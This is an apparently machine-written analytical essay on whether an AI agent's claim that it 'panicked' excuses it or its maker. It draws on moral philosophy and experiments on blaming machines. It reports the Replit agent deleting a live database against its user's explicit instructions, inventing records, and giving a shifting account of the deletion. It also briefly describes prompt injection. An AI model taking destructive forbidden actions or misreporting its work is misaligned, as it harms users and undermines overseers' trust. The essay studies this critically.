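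- If finishing tonight ranks higher, asking can turn out worse, since the user may have gone to bed. Now the agent has an excuse.

Lemkin's instructions had put permission first, so on this definition the agent has no excuse, whatever its internal state. The definition is stricter than ordinary morality in that it doesn't allow for an honest mistake about a command, because the agent in the model knows exactly how the world works and is uncertain only about what others will do.

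### An agent that isn't answerable needs no excuse

If the agent is not answerable for its actions, most of this discussion doesn't apply to it. Like a sleepwalker, it has nothing to excuse, and "I panicked" at most describes a fault. If the agent is answerable, it needs an excuse, and the excuse must be true. In either case, saying "I panicked" doesn't by itself reduce the agent's blame.

There is a middle ground between the two, because answerability comes in degrees. Strawson admitted that he was dealing in "crude dichotomies". We hold a ten-year-old to a promise, for example, but not to a mortgage. An AI agent might likewise be answerable for ignoring a plain instruction but not for a subtle error of judgment. But a partly answerable agent still needs a true excuse for whatever it has to answer for, so a false excuse has no more value in this middle case.

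The demand for proof is easier to attack as unfair, because people often take each other's word about panic. They have good reasons to do so. They know from their own lives that humans panic in emergencies, they can often see it in a person's face, and someone who lies about it risks being caught and remembered for it. A language model's claim of panic comes with none of these assurances, so it needs some outside support, though this can fall well short of certainty. The support needn't come from the agent. If engineers found from the logs and the model's internals that the conditions were met, an answerable agent would have an excuse even if it had never mentioned panic.

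Strawson's minor subgroup offers a better excuse. It covers people who are normally answerable but were not themselves when they acted, such as someone under post-hypnotic suggestion. Attackers can do something similar to an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or file that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. If agents were answerable to begin with, one that deleted a database on an attacker's hidden instructions would have an excuse worth considering. Replit's agent had no such excuse, and it ignored instructions from its own user.

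A company that calls its agent a mere tool can't also ask for the sympathy due to someone who panicked, because that sympathy presupposes that the agent could have been to blame. The company should also be careful about arguing that nobody can sue or punish an agent, since that has no bearing on whether the agent was at fault. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, contrasts excuses with diplomatic immunity, which protects a diplomat from prosecution without clearing him of anything. An agent with no money to pay damages has a similar kind of protection.

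### Whether a machine can be answerable

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders made the best-known case for machines as moral agents in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside trigger, and can adapt the rules by which its state changes. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind, feelings or free will. They answer the complaint that punishing software is absurd by arguing that such an agent is accountable, as the source of the evil, without being responsible for it. They say the right response is to repair, disconnect or delete it.

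Replit's agent plausibly counts as a source of harm on Floridi and Sanders's account, but that doesn't excuse it. Their account stops short of making a machine something we could forgive. Repairing or disconnecting a machine belongs to what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and people don't treat a machine more leniently when they repair it because it panicked.

Christian List goes further in "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021), asking why AI systems should be treated differently from companies and governments, which people already hold responsible even though an organization as such feels nothing. On criteria he developed with Philip Pettit, a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge what would be right, and has the control to act on that judgment. Today's agents meet more of these criteria than Floridi and Sanders could have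 expected in 2004. Replit's agent faced such a choice and afterwards correctly judged that it had violated Lemkin's instructions, but it didn't act on such a judgment when it made the choice. Human wrongdoers fail in the same way, so one lapse doesn't prove that the agent lacked control.

Carissa Véliz argues the other side in "Moral Zombies" (2021). She compares algorithms to zombies, imaginary beings that behave like us but feel nothing. She argues that you must have been hurt to understand what it is to hurt someone. In her view, values are only items on a list for a system that feels nothing, perhaps with numerical weights. The system cannot care about any of them, so it cannot act for moral reasons. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, also raises a political worry. AI is a tool built by people with their own interests, and he argues that the more we humanize it, the more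 easily they dodge responsibility.

Véliz's argument is more convincing for cruelty than for lost data. An agent can probably understand that a man wants to keep his records, and has forbidden it to touch them, without ever having suffered. Her argument also depends on AI systems having no feelings, which is harder to be sure of than it used to be. Wasserziehr's worry is a good reason to be careful about how we talk about agents, but it can't settle what they are. An agent could be answerable for its actions even if its maker would find that convenient.

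People do get angry at agents, as Lemkin did, but their anger doesn't show that the agents are responsible, even though Strawson based his account of responsibility on reactions like resentment. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) collects criticisms of that approach. One, from Kate Manne, is that such reactions often follow differences in power and keep vulnerable groups in line, rather than tracking moral judgments. If resentment can be misplaced among people, it can certainly be misplaced when directed at software.

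Strawson wrote that to ask for forgiveness is partly to repudiate the attitude behind the act for the future. A person who says "I panicked, and I'm sorry" is committing to train, slow down, or hand the job to somebody else. An AI agent that writes the same words usually commits to nothing, because the next session starts from the same model without the promise unless someone saves it where later sessions will read it. Agents with lasting memory might eventually keep such commitments, which would strengthen the case for treating them as answerable. That case is weak at present, but nobody has shown that a machine could never be answerable.

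### The responsibility gap

If the agent can't be held responsible, perhaps nobody can. Andreas Matthias named this problem in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). We hold the maker or operator of an ordinary machine responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience keeps changing its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behavior. Matthias argues that blaming them would therefore be unjust, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

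Agents like Replit's don't quite match his description, since their models usually stay fixed between updates. But his argument depends on unpredictability, and nobody can predict everything these agents will do.

According to Stedtler and Leventi, the philosopher Fabio Tollon denies that there is a crisis here. He thinks we can reasonably take the objective attitude toward AI systems, treating them as things to be managed, and still attribute responsibility to people in three familiar senses: attributability (whether an act reflects on someone), answerability (whether we can ask someone for reasons) and accountability (whether we can hold someone to the consequences).

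Matthias looks for somebody who controlled the harmful act. Perhaps nobody did, but people did decide to release the agent, to let it write to live data, and to rely on an instruction in capitals where a technical lock would have worked. Similarly, we blame an owner who lets an excitable dog off the lead in a playground, even though the owner can't predict which child it will knock over. Blaming people for these earlier decisions closes most of the responsibility gap. But carelessly running a risk is usually less bad than knowingly doing the harm, so the blame we can fairly place may feel too small for the loss.

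### An excuse covers only the one who has it

Suppose a bus company hires a driver who twice let go of the wheel in training when a car cut in front of her. She tells her manager that heavy traffic frightens her and asks for a quiet route, but the company gives her its busiest route. In her second month, a cyclist swerves, she panics, and the bus hits a shelter and injures three people.

She may have quite a good excuse. The panic was real, it took away her control, and she did what she could to avoid being in that position (though Gardner might say that she should have resigned). But this doesn't excuse the company, because the people who drew up the schedule weren't panicking. An excuse rests on the state someone was in, so it protects only that person, while a justification can protect others too. If she had steered into an empty shelter to avoid a child, she would have done the right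 thing, and neither she nor the company would have a wrong to answer for.

Her excuse also makes things worse for the company, because it links the injuries to the weakness it had ignored. Suppose that she had been lying, and had really been reading her phone. The company would still have been foolish to give her that route, but its foolishness would have had nothing to do with the crash. A true excuse strengthens the case against an employer when four things hold:

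- The employer knew of the weakness, or would have known if it had taken reasonable care.
- It gave the person work in which that weakness could hurt someone.
- It could have taken a reasonable precaution.
- The weakness contributed to the harm.

Without the warning signs, the excuse adds nothing. If a driver with twenty calm years behind her panics once, we learn that people sometimes panic, and the company is no worse than unlucky. (The law has its own rules about when employers answer for their staff, and they don't depend entirely on blame.)

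An AI agent's claim that it "panicked" implies that it may run destructive commands when the data looks wrong. If so, the product has a weakness, and the company that sells it is badly placed to offer that weakness as a defense. Replit doesn't seem to have tried. Masad said that the deletion should never have been possible, and a bus company ought to say the same about its schedule. The company also can't shift as much blame to the agent as a bus company can to its driver. The driver is a responsible adult who took the job, so some blame might stay with her. If the agent isn't answerable, it can't take any of the blame, and its panic is closer to a mechanical fault such as a brake failure.

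How much warning each party had is less clear. Anyone who builds coding agents knows that they sometimes run the wrong command, so Replit had reason to protect live data even without a theory of panic. Anthropic's researchers published their work on the "panicked" vector only in 2026, after the incident, but developers and deployers who have read it can't rule out such a state. Lemkin also had warning, because he had caught the agent inventing records days earlier, and the agent's excuse doesn't excuse him either. Unlike Replit, though, he didn't know that testing and live use shared one database.

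### Failures that nobody could foresee

A company's best answer to this is that it had no warning. Language models do things that their developers neither intended nor predicted. A company might test an agent over a million sessions, see nothing wrong, and find the fault in the next one. After the harm, people will think it was obvious, because those who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Stedtler and Leventi cite research on this hindsight bias. The bus company's schedule looks outrageous partly because the story mentions the training incidents first, whereas a real company would have had them in a file with hundreds of others.

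The objection shows that a company isn't to blame for everything its agent does. But the company only needed to foresee that an agent with access to live data might one day damage that data, and it could do so without predicting that the agent would see an empty result, enter some odd internal state and run `npm run db:push`. Separating test data from live data protects against such damage whether the cause is panic, confusion, carelessness or bad luck. Replit began separating them within days, although the speed of the repair doesn't prove that the need for it was obvious beforehand.

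Some harms will be of a new kind, and some will happen despite precautions that were reasonable at the time. In those cases the company has the same excuse that Duff gives the man who breaks the vase. The company did not know, and nobody could fairly have expected it to know. Because this excuse is about the company's knowledge, the company has to support it with records of what it tested, what it had heard from users and what it decided. The agent's statement that it panicked does not show what the company knew. On Duff's view, we must answer even for harm we cause without fault, so the company still owes its users an explanation, and arguably some help with the damage.

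An AI agent also can't use the excuse of panic or confusion very often. Scott and Lyman observed that people accept a plea of accident because any one person rarely has accidents, and that someone who keeps having the same accident becomes known as clumsy. Unlike a driver who panics, the same model may be running in thousands of sessions at once, so a weakness in one session is probably present in the others. The second customer to lose a database because of that weakness will reasonably ask what the company did after the first loss.

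## How people decide how much to blame a machine

An agent's excuse can reduce blame only by changing something that people consider when they judge, whether or not it meets the philosophers' conditions. The Path Model of Blame is a theory of what people consider and in what order. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) set out the model to describe how people judge one another, and other researchers have since applied it to machines.

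### The Path Model

Suppose a design studio tells an AI agent to free up space on its shared drive, and the agent deletes a folder of client drawings. On the Path Model, someone at the studio who wonders whom to blame works through these questions:

1. Did something bad happen? The drawings are gone, which is enough to make people angry, but anger can exist without anyone to blame.
2. Did someone or something capable of acting cause it? If the disk simply failed, there is nobody to blame. A candidate for blame must also be able to understand norms, remember them and adjust its behavior to them, which is why people don't blame infants.
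3. Was it intentional?
4. If so, what were the reasons? A good reason can remove almost all the blame, while a selfish or vengeful one adds to it.
5. If it was unintentional, should the candidate have prevented it (obligation), and could it have done so (capacity)? Capacity includes both foreseeing the loss and being able to stop it.

People don't always work through every step. When they hear of a school shooting, for example, they settle the questions of cause, intention and reasons at once. The evidence is better for the separate steps than for the whole sequence. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that few experiments have varied whether the person had a duty, because most use stories about people who obviously did. They also acknowledge that the first tests of the complete model came from their own laboratory.

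The model's most distinctive claim is that judgments split at the third question. Once people decide that an act was unintentional, they ask about prevention instead of reasons. An excuse can therefore change which question people ask next, as well as adding a sympathetic detail.

### Where each excuse enters

An agent that says "I was confused" is making a claim about what it knew. If the studio's agent mistook the drawings for duplicates, it didn't know it was destroying the only copies, so people should judge the loss unintentional. The claim also bears on capacity, because an agent that didn't know what the folder held may have been unable to foresee the loss, unless it could easily have checked.

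Blame also depends on which event people are judging. The agent meant to delete the folder but didn't mean to lose the drawings. People angry about the deletion will ask for the agent's reasons, while those angry about the loss will ask whether it was preventable. Lemkin had both complaints against Replit's agent.

The excuse "I panicked" suggests that the agent never really decided to do harm, which counts against intention, and that it couldn't stop itself, which counts against capacity. *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012), which presents an earlier version of the model, mentions events that "unfolded too quickly" as a temporary limit on someone's capacity. Panic is also a limit of that kind if the listener believes that software can be overwhelmed. The excuse doesn't affect obligation, since a person who panicked may still have had a duty to prevent the harm.

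An agent that says "I was following instructions" is giving a reason for what it did, which is how people explain intentional acts. This is closer to a justification than an excuse, because the agent presents the deletion as the right thing to do given its instructions. It also gives people someone else to blame, the person who wrote the instructions.

### What research on human excuses adds

The psychologist Bernard Weiner put more weight on control. In his model, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarizes it, people first ask whether the cause lay in the person or the situation, then whether the person could control it, and then whether there were mitigating circumstances. Blame depends on whether the person had a reasonable alternative. In a standard example, people don't blame someone whose obesity comes from an uncontrollable medical condition, but they may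 blame that person if a change of diet would help and they haven't tried it.

People who make excuses seem to know that they will be blamed less for things outside their control. In studies that Weiner and colleagues published in 1987, people who had broken a social engagement tended to hide reasons within their control, such as not wanting to go, and to offer ones outside it, such as car trouble. People who had been kept waiting were also less angry after a good excuse than after a bad one or none. By Weiner's standard, "I panicked" is a better excuse than "I was careless", because people think of panic as harder to avoid than carelessness.

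Excuses can also backfire. Barry Schlenker and colleagues argued in "Excuses and Character" (2001) that people who make excuses risk looking deceptive, self-absorbed and ineffectual, and that others may come to see them as unreliable. An AI agent's excuse carries the same risk, since a user who believes that the agent panicked has good reason to stop trusting it with databases.

### Two predictions

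These theories support two rival predictions about what a self-excuse does.

One possibility is that the excuse lowers blame for both the agent and the company that sells it. People blame unintentional harm less than intentional harm, so an excuse that makes the deletion look like an accident should make the incident seem less bad. This is most likely if people don't separate the agent from the company. A customer who thinks of both as "Replit" may forgive both.

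Second, when people see the loss as unintentional, they blame the agent less and ask who should have prevented it and who could have. They can ask this about the developer and the deployer as well as the agent. Malle and colleagues point out that people blame pet owners, parents and managers in this way for harm they didn't directly cause, by treating a failure to prevent it as a cause.

An older experiment by Fincham and Shultz, which Malle and colleagues reanalyze, shows how this might work. A prankster hides someone's ring in a shampoo bottle. If the ring slips from the prankster's hand and goes down the drain, participants rate the prankster's blame at 7.9 on a scale from 1 to 9. The rating is 5.6 if a second person deliberately sends the ring down the drain, and 7.2 if the second person does it by accident and the prankster could have foreseen that.

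A company that gives an agent access to live data is like the prankster. If the agent destroyed the data on purpose, its intention might reduce the company's blame. But an agent that says it panicked is describing an accident, and a foreseeable accident doesn't reduce the company's blame in this way. The comparison is loose because the second person in the story is a human, while the agent is a product.

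To tell the predictions apart, a researcher would give one group the agent's excuse and another group a plain record of the commands it ran, then ask both groups how much they blame the agent and, separately, the company. The first prediction is that the excuse lowers blame for both the agent and the company. The second is that it lowers blame for the agent but raises blame for the company or leaves it unchanged. Both predictions are wrong if the excuse doesn't lower blame for the agent, either because people don't believe it or because it backfires.

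### Who chose the harmful act

Most research on blaming machines uses machines that offer no excuse, so we can't use it to choose between these predictions, but it can show how people divide blame before any excuse has an effect. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026), Carro and Lagnado reported five studies in which British and American participants read versions of a story about an AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts, causing millions of dollars in losses. In the basic version, a user named Henry Brown asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses the method itself.

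Fifty people read this version in Study 1 and rated the AI and the user separately on a scale from 0 to 100. Mean blame was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user. Participants also thought the AI was more of a cause of the losses (80.4 against 42.2) and better able to foresee them (67.9 against 38.1), and that the losses would have been less likely without the AI than without the user. Of their written explanations, 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm. These are much the same considerations as in the Path Model.

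Later studies changed who chose the hacking, who carried it out and who else was involved, with about 50 to 80 people reading each version. The mean blame scores were:

| Version of the story | AI | Human user | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking, AI does it | 47 | 87 | |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 | |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 | |
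| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 57 | 87 | |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 26 | 94 | |
| User orders the hacking, developer had ignored a warning | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| AI chooses hacking, developer had tested too little | 68 | 36 | 82 |

People blamed an AI about 26 points less when it really was following a user's instructions than when it chose the crime itself, and they blamed the user about 37 points more. An agent could therefore reduce its blame by saying it was following instructions, if people believe it. Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the crime didn't change how much blame anyone got.

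In Study 3, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles so that the AI made the request and the human did the hacking. The AI that chose to hack in Study 1 got more blame than its user, but a human who made the same choice in Study 3 got a blame rating of 94, about 20 points more than the AI. The gap was twice as large for obeying an order to hack, at 87 for a human and 47 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human is freer to refuse. However, some participants may have found the swapped story hard to take seriously, because the AI wants the money to launch its own political campaign.

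### Adding the developer

In Study 4, participants also read about the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer had not run adequate security tests, which experts said could have predicted the failure. Participants who read this version blamed the developer most (82.2), followed by the AI (68.5) and the user (36.4). In Study 2, which used the same story without a developer, the user scored 49.7 and the AI about 74. Only the drop in blame for the user was statistically significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party affects how much people blame other humans, but not how much they blame the AI.

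The data do not fully support that conclusion. The user's blame fell by about 13 points and the AI's by about 5, but the difference between those two drops was not significant. The story had also changed, with the user now leaving the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. That should have increased his blame, which makes the drop more striking, but the comparison is between separate groups of people in separate studies.

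In the other version, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could find ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. The developer's blame was 77.8, not significantly different from its blame for testing too little. Participants apparently blamed a company about as much for failing to look for the danger as for ignoring a danger it had found, although in this version a malicious user had ordered the crime and may have drawn some of their attention.

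These scores show that people blame a developer heavily when they read that it did something wrong. For the second prediction to hold, an excuse would have to make people look for the developer's mistakes without being told about them, and the scores don't show that people do this. Someone who reads only that an agent "panicked" may never learn what testing the company did.

In Study 5, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI chose the crime, participants gave the tool a blame rating of 79, the model 70 and the user 28. The user's rating was 50 when the AI was a single system. The user had done the same thing in both versions, so describing the AI in more detail was enough to make him look less guilty. Replit's agent had a similar structure, with a model from one company inside software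 from another. But participants judged components, and might have divided the blame differently between two companies.

In every version where the AI chose the crime, it acted deliberately, so its conduct is on the intentional path. If an agent deletes drawings by mistake, its conduct is on the unintentional path, and people may divide the blame quite differently.

### When the machine explains its decision

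*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies of how an AI system's explanation for its decision affects blame. In total, 1,153 people read about a system that turned down a job applicant or wrongly gave an emergency patient low priority. The system gave no explanation, an ordinary one (such as the applicant's lack of experience) or a discriminatory one (such as that she was a woman). Participants rated how much they blamed the AI, its developer and its user (the firm or hospital) on a scale from 0 to 6.

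The ordinary explanation didn't change how much people blamed anyone. The discriminatory one increased blame for the developer most and for the user somewhat less, but overall it had almost no effect on blame for the AI. If people treat excuses similarly, an agent's excuse, such as "I panicked", might affect blame for its developer more than blame for the agent. But explaining a decision isn't the same as excusing it, and none of these systems admitted having done anything wrong.

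People also expected less of the AI. In the second study, participants rated its responsibility for making sure the decision was correct at 3.3, compared with 4.4 for the developer and 4.7 for the hospital. Under the Path Model, this difference supports the second prediction, because an excuse that makes a harm look unintentional leads people to ask who had a duty to prevent it, and participants assigned that duty mainly to the humans.

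The best predictor of blame for the AI was whether participants thought a machine could be blamed at all. Lima and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for their ratings. Those who pointed to the machine's own role rated its blame about 1.8 points higher than others did, and those who rejected the idea of blaming software rated it about 1.4 points lower. Adding these categories to the statistical model raised the share of variation in blame for the AI that it explained from 3% to 44%. Some of this is circular, because people wrote the reasons to explain their ratings, and someone who has just given a machine no blame is likely to write that software can't be blamed.

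Participants who emphasized the machine's role blamed its developer slightly more, by about a third of a point. Lima and colleagues suggest that some people treat the AI and its developer as much the same thing, and that others hold the developer responsible for the AI as they would a boss for an employee. If the first group is large, an excuse that makes people more sympathetic to an agent could also make them more sympathetic to its developer, as in the first prediction.

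### Less blame after real harm

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people a story about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that "can take his own decisions", and he either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions many people fell seriously ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody did.

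What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on blame, whatever kind of agent Jarvis was. Ignorance reduced blame for a robot as well as for a person, so an AI agent that says it was confused may be blamed less. Participants were also as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as that it "had information" about it, which suggests they weren't just using "knew" loosely.

But participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because bad results usually increase how much people blame each other. Their favored explanation is that after serious harm people want a human who can answer for it, so they blame the robot less. This would fit the second prediction well, but they didn't ask participants about blame for any human behind the robot, so nobody knows whether participants were looking for one.

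The effect is also uncertain. The difference was barely statistically significant when Jarvis knew about the pollution (p = .047), and not significant when he didn't. Lima and colleagues found the opposite in their medical stories, where participants blamed the AI more if the patient died. Their participants also rated the developer and the hospital, so they didn't need to blame the AI less in order to reserve blame for a human. That may explain the opposite result, but the two sets of stories also differed in many other ways.

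### Whether one party's blame reduces another's

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied cases in driving, medicine and military decisions where a human and a machine each act independently. Across three studies with 628 participants, people blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine. In the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other.

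This seems to conflict with Lima and colleagues, who found that blaming the AI didn't reduce blame for the developer. The difference is probably due to how the parties are related. When two independent drivers collide, one driver's mistake can explain the crash instead of the other's. A developer's poor testing explains why the AI made its mistake, so people can consistently blame both. An agent's excuse usually concerns parties related in this second way, so people who blame the agent less won't automatically blame the company more. They would need some reason to think the company could have prevented the harm.

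### Why studies disagree about machines and people

Studies have variously found that people blame machines more than humans, less than humans, or about the same. Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies compare. In Study 1 of Carro and Lagnado, the AI got more blame than a human who had done something much more innocent, while in Study 3 it got less than a human who had done the same thing as the AI. These results are compatible, but either could mislead if reported alone. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, cites a similar contrast in research on cars. Awad and colleagues found less blame for the automated member of a driving team when both drivers had erred, while Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones.

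Blame also depends on the scenario. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), people gave AI and human advisers on bail decisions similar amounts of blame. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz described a dilemma in which a runaway train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it, which kills one. With neutral wording, participants blamed a human much more for diverting the train (47.9 out of 100) than for doing nothing (27.8), but blamed a mechanical-looking robot slightly more for doing nothing. When the same text came with a picture of a humanlike robot, the pattern of blame was closer to the one for a human. The effect is small, and it didn't appear in the second of their three experiments.

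People's answers also depend on which question a study asks. Stuart and Kneer found almost no difference between the robot and the human when they asked how wrong the action was, but some difference when they asked about blame. Studies that ask who is "responsible" are even harder to compare, because the word can mean causing something, having a duty or deserving blame. Malle and colleagues call the word "hopelessly equivocal" and leave it out of their model.

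Average blame ratings can hide the people who refuse to blame a machine at all. In experiments by Malle and Scheutz, between 23% and 36% of participants rejected artificial agents as targets of blame, many of them by setting the scale to zero. If 30 people out of 100 give a robot zero and the other 70 give it 60, the average is 42. The robot then seems to get less blame than a human whom everyone rates at 60, even though most people judged the two alike. In one experiment, participants appeared to blame the robot less than the human, but the difference disappeared once Malle and Scheutz left out the people who had rejected the robot as a target.

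People who assign the agent no blame complicate any test of its self-excuse. They can't blame it less after hearing that it panicked, so including them makes the excuse seem weaker than it is among people who do blame machines. They may still change how much they blame the company, which is another reason to ask about each party separately.

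## What changes when a machine apologizes, denies or makes excuses

Researchers who study what a machine should say after it fails mostly want to know how it can regain people's trust. Trust is the willingness to depend on the machine again, which is different from blaming it for what it has already done. A restaurant customer may not blame a nervous trainee waiter for dropping a tray, but still prefer that someone else serve her. She may also still blame her mechanic for overcharging her once, but trust him to fix her brakes. An experiment that measures trust therefore gives only indirect evidence about whether an excuse such as "I panicked" reduces blame.

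### A computer partner that "caught a virus"

*It's (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation*, by Buchholz, Kulms and Kopp, reports a small experiment in which the researchers tested a self-excuse and also asked participants who was responsible. The 36 participants, mostly students at Bielefeld University in Germany, played a puzzle game similar to Tetris, each taking turns placing blocks with Sam, an animated character on the screen. Each pair had to fill enough lines to enter a top-ten list, which the researchers had rigged so that everyone failed. Sam always chose its block first and left the participant with the other one, so participants had some reason to blame it.

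In one group, Sam looked regretful at the end and called itself "somehow responsible for our failure". It said it couldn't concentrate because it had caught a virus, then apologized and promised that this wouldn't happen again. In the other group, Sam looked angry and told the participant, "Now it is your fault that we lost!"

People liked the apologetic Sam much better than the Sam that blamed them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its trustworthiness at 3.81, compared with 2.55 for the other Sam, and their wish to play with it again at 4.00, compared with 2.33. They rated the two about equally competent (3.12 and 2.90). Participants also decided how many of four coins to give Sam, knowing that each coin would double in value and that Sam could give them coins in the same way. They gave the apologetic Sam about one coin more on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

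Participants then chose who was responsible for the result: Sam, themselves or both equally. About half (53%) chose both. The group given the excuse and apology saw Sam much more favorably than the other group did, but the two groups' answers about responsibility did not differ significantly.

The study was too small to show that responsibility really stayed the same. If an excuse cut the share of people choosing a particular answer from 50% to 25%, a study would need about 58 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. This one had about 18. Sam's words may also have had some influence, since 12 of the 17 people who named a single party named the one Sam had blamed. That could easily be luck, because 17 coin tosses come up heads at least 12 times in about 7% of cases. If it wasn't luck, people may blame a machine more when it takes the blame, because some of them simply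 agree with it.

The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the excuse. Sam's excuse about a virus came with an apology, a promise and a sad face, and the study compared this response with that of a partner that insulted people. Buchholz and colleagues acknowledge that they needed another group, in which Sam blamed itself without trying to repair trust.

### Machines that blame themselves or the user

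Other experiments leave out the excuse and change only whom the machine blames. In *Critic, compatriot, or chump?* (Groom, Chen and colleagues, 2010), participants taught a robot their personal preferences. The robot performed poorly and then blamed the participant, the team or itself. Participants reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them and preferred the robot that blamed itself to the other two.

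People might like a robot that blames itself because it is being honest, or because they enjoy hearing it take the blame. *I think you are doing a bad job!* (van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, 2021) separated these possibilities by varying whether the blame was correct. Sixty people recruited on a university campus played a picture-counting game with Pepper, a humanoid robot whose answers were supplied by a hidden experimenter. Every team finished sixth. The results screen showed that either the robot or the participant had done worse, and Pepper then said, "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job". In half of the cases, Pepper's remark contradicted the scores.

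Participants found the self-blaming robot friendlier and more trustworthy as a character, and they were more willing to work with it again, but they did not find it significantly more reliable. In a second round, the robot disagreed with most of the participant's answers. People gave way to the self-blaming robot slightly more often, but this difference was not significant either.

Whether Pepper was right made almost no difference. Van der Hoorn and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the robot even more when it blamed itself wrongly, but the evidence is thin. It consists of a friendliness result that just missed significance (p = .056) and a significant result for how humanlike the robot seemed, which isn't quite the same as liking it. The safer conclusion is that the study found no penalty for a false confession, though with only 15 people in each condition, it could have missed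 a modest one.

If people respond favorably to a machine that takes the blame, whether or not it deserves it, their reaction to a real agent's confession is no evidence that the confession is accurate. However, the stakes in the game were low. Participants could win only a place in a lottery for a €10 gift card, and van der Hoorn and colleagues suspect that some people found it funny when the robot blamed the wrong player. Someone who had lost a database would probably care more about whether the agent's account was true.

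Self-blame may also have an advantage mostly because people react badly to being blamed. Almost everyone Pepper blamed responded indignantly. When Pepper blamed itself, a few people felt sorry for it, and most ignored the remark. Neither this study nor the one by Groom and colleagues included a robot that blamed nobody, so neither can show that self-blame improved anyone's opinion of the robot.

### "I hit the wrong button"

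In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati tested an excuse of honest error and measured what people did in response. Eighty-two people aged 18 to 32 each played ten rounds of a space-shooting game against Echo, a small humanoid robot. Players occasionally received a bonus, which they could use either to score extra points or to freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant's spaceship, but it did so during that round.

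Echo reacted at once. With some participants it exclaimed, "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!", an excuse that presents the broken promise as a mistake. With the others it celebrated, saying, "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, Echo either apologized and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied pushing the button and claimed not to know how it had happened. In the next round the participant received a bonus and could freeze Echo in return.

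| Echo's first reaction | Echo's statement after the round | Participants who froze Echo in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong button | Apology | 3 of 21 |
| Wrong button | Denial | 6 of 21 |
| Celebration | Apology | 6 of 20 |
| Celebration | Denial | 12 of 20 |

Overall, 21% of people retaliated after hearing the excuse, compared with 45% after hearing the celebration. People retaliated twice as often after a denial (44%) as after an apology (22%).

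Retaliation is closer to blame than trust is, because it responds to what the robot has already done. Participants also earned fewer points by retaliating, about 58 on average when they used the bonus to freeze Echo compared with about 90 when they used it to score. When asked to explain their choices, many of those who had frozen Echo at the first opportunity wrote about getting even. But most participants also mentioned strategy, and some may have frozen a rival only because they thought it would help them win.

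A machine can probably make people less inclined to punish it by saying it made an honest mistake. The size of this effect is unclear because Sebo and colleagues compared the excuse with gloating, not with silence, and some of the difference must come from people provoked by the gloating. The difference also disappeared by the participants' second and third bonuses, so it may have reflected temper more than settled judgment.

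Echo's excuse also had the advantage of coming immediately, before anyone had complained, which many agents' excuses don't. Replit's agent first wrote that something had cleared the data, and it mentioned panic only when questioned. People may well find an excuse less convincing when it comes late and replaces an earlier story.

At the end, participants rated their trust in Echo on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had heard the excuse and the apology gave it 3.54. Trust was lower among those who had heard the excuse followed by a denial (2.73) or the celebration followed by an apology (2.88). Those who had heard the celebration followed by a denial retaliated most, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly from any other group's, so the questionnaire alone would have missed the strongest reaction in the study. Sebo and colleagues suggest that the retaliation was an immediate reaction,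 while the questionnaire gave people time to reflect.

Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that Echo had lied to them. Agreement was highest, at 6.50 out of 7, when Echo had celebrated and then apologized with the words "I promised I wouldn't, and I did." It was 5.05 when Echo had celebrated and then denied everything. A confession can therefore make people more certain that a wrong took place, even if it also calms them down.

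### When a denial works

Sebo and colleagues based their design on research about people. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed participants a taped job interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. Participants trusted her more when she apologized if the accusation was that she hadn't known the tax code, but more when she denied it if the accusation was that she had done it on purpose. The usual explanation is that people treat one failure as weak evidence about someone's skill but one dishonest act as strong evidence about their character, so admitting dishonesty damages trust much more than admitting a lack of skill.

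The results for Echo show the same pattern, but only half of it is statistically clear. Apology did better than denial when Echo had claimed to hit the wrong button, but denial's advantage over apology when Echo had celebrated could be due to chance.

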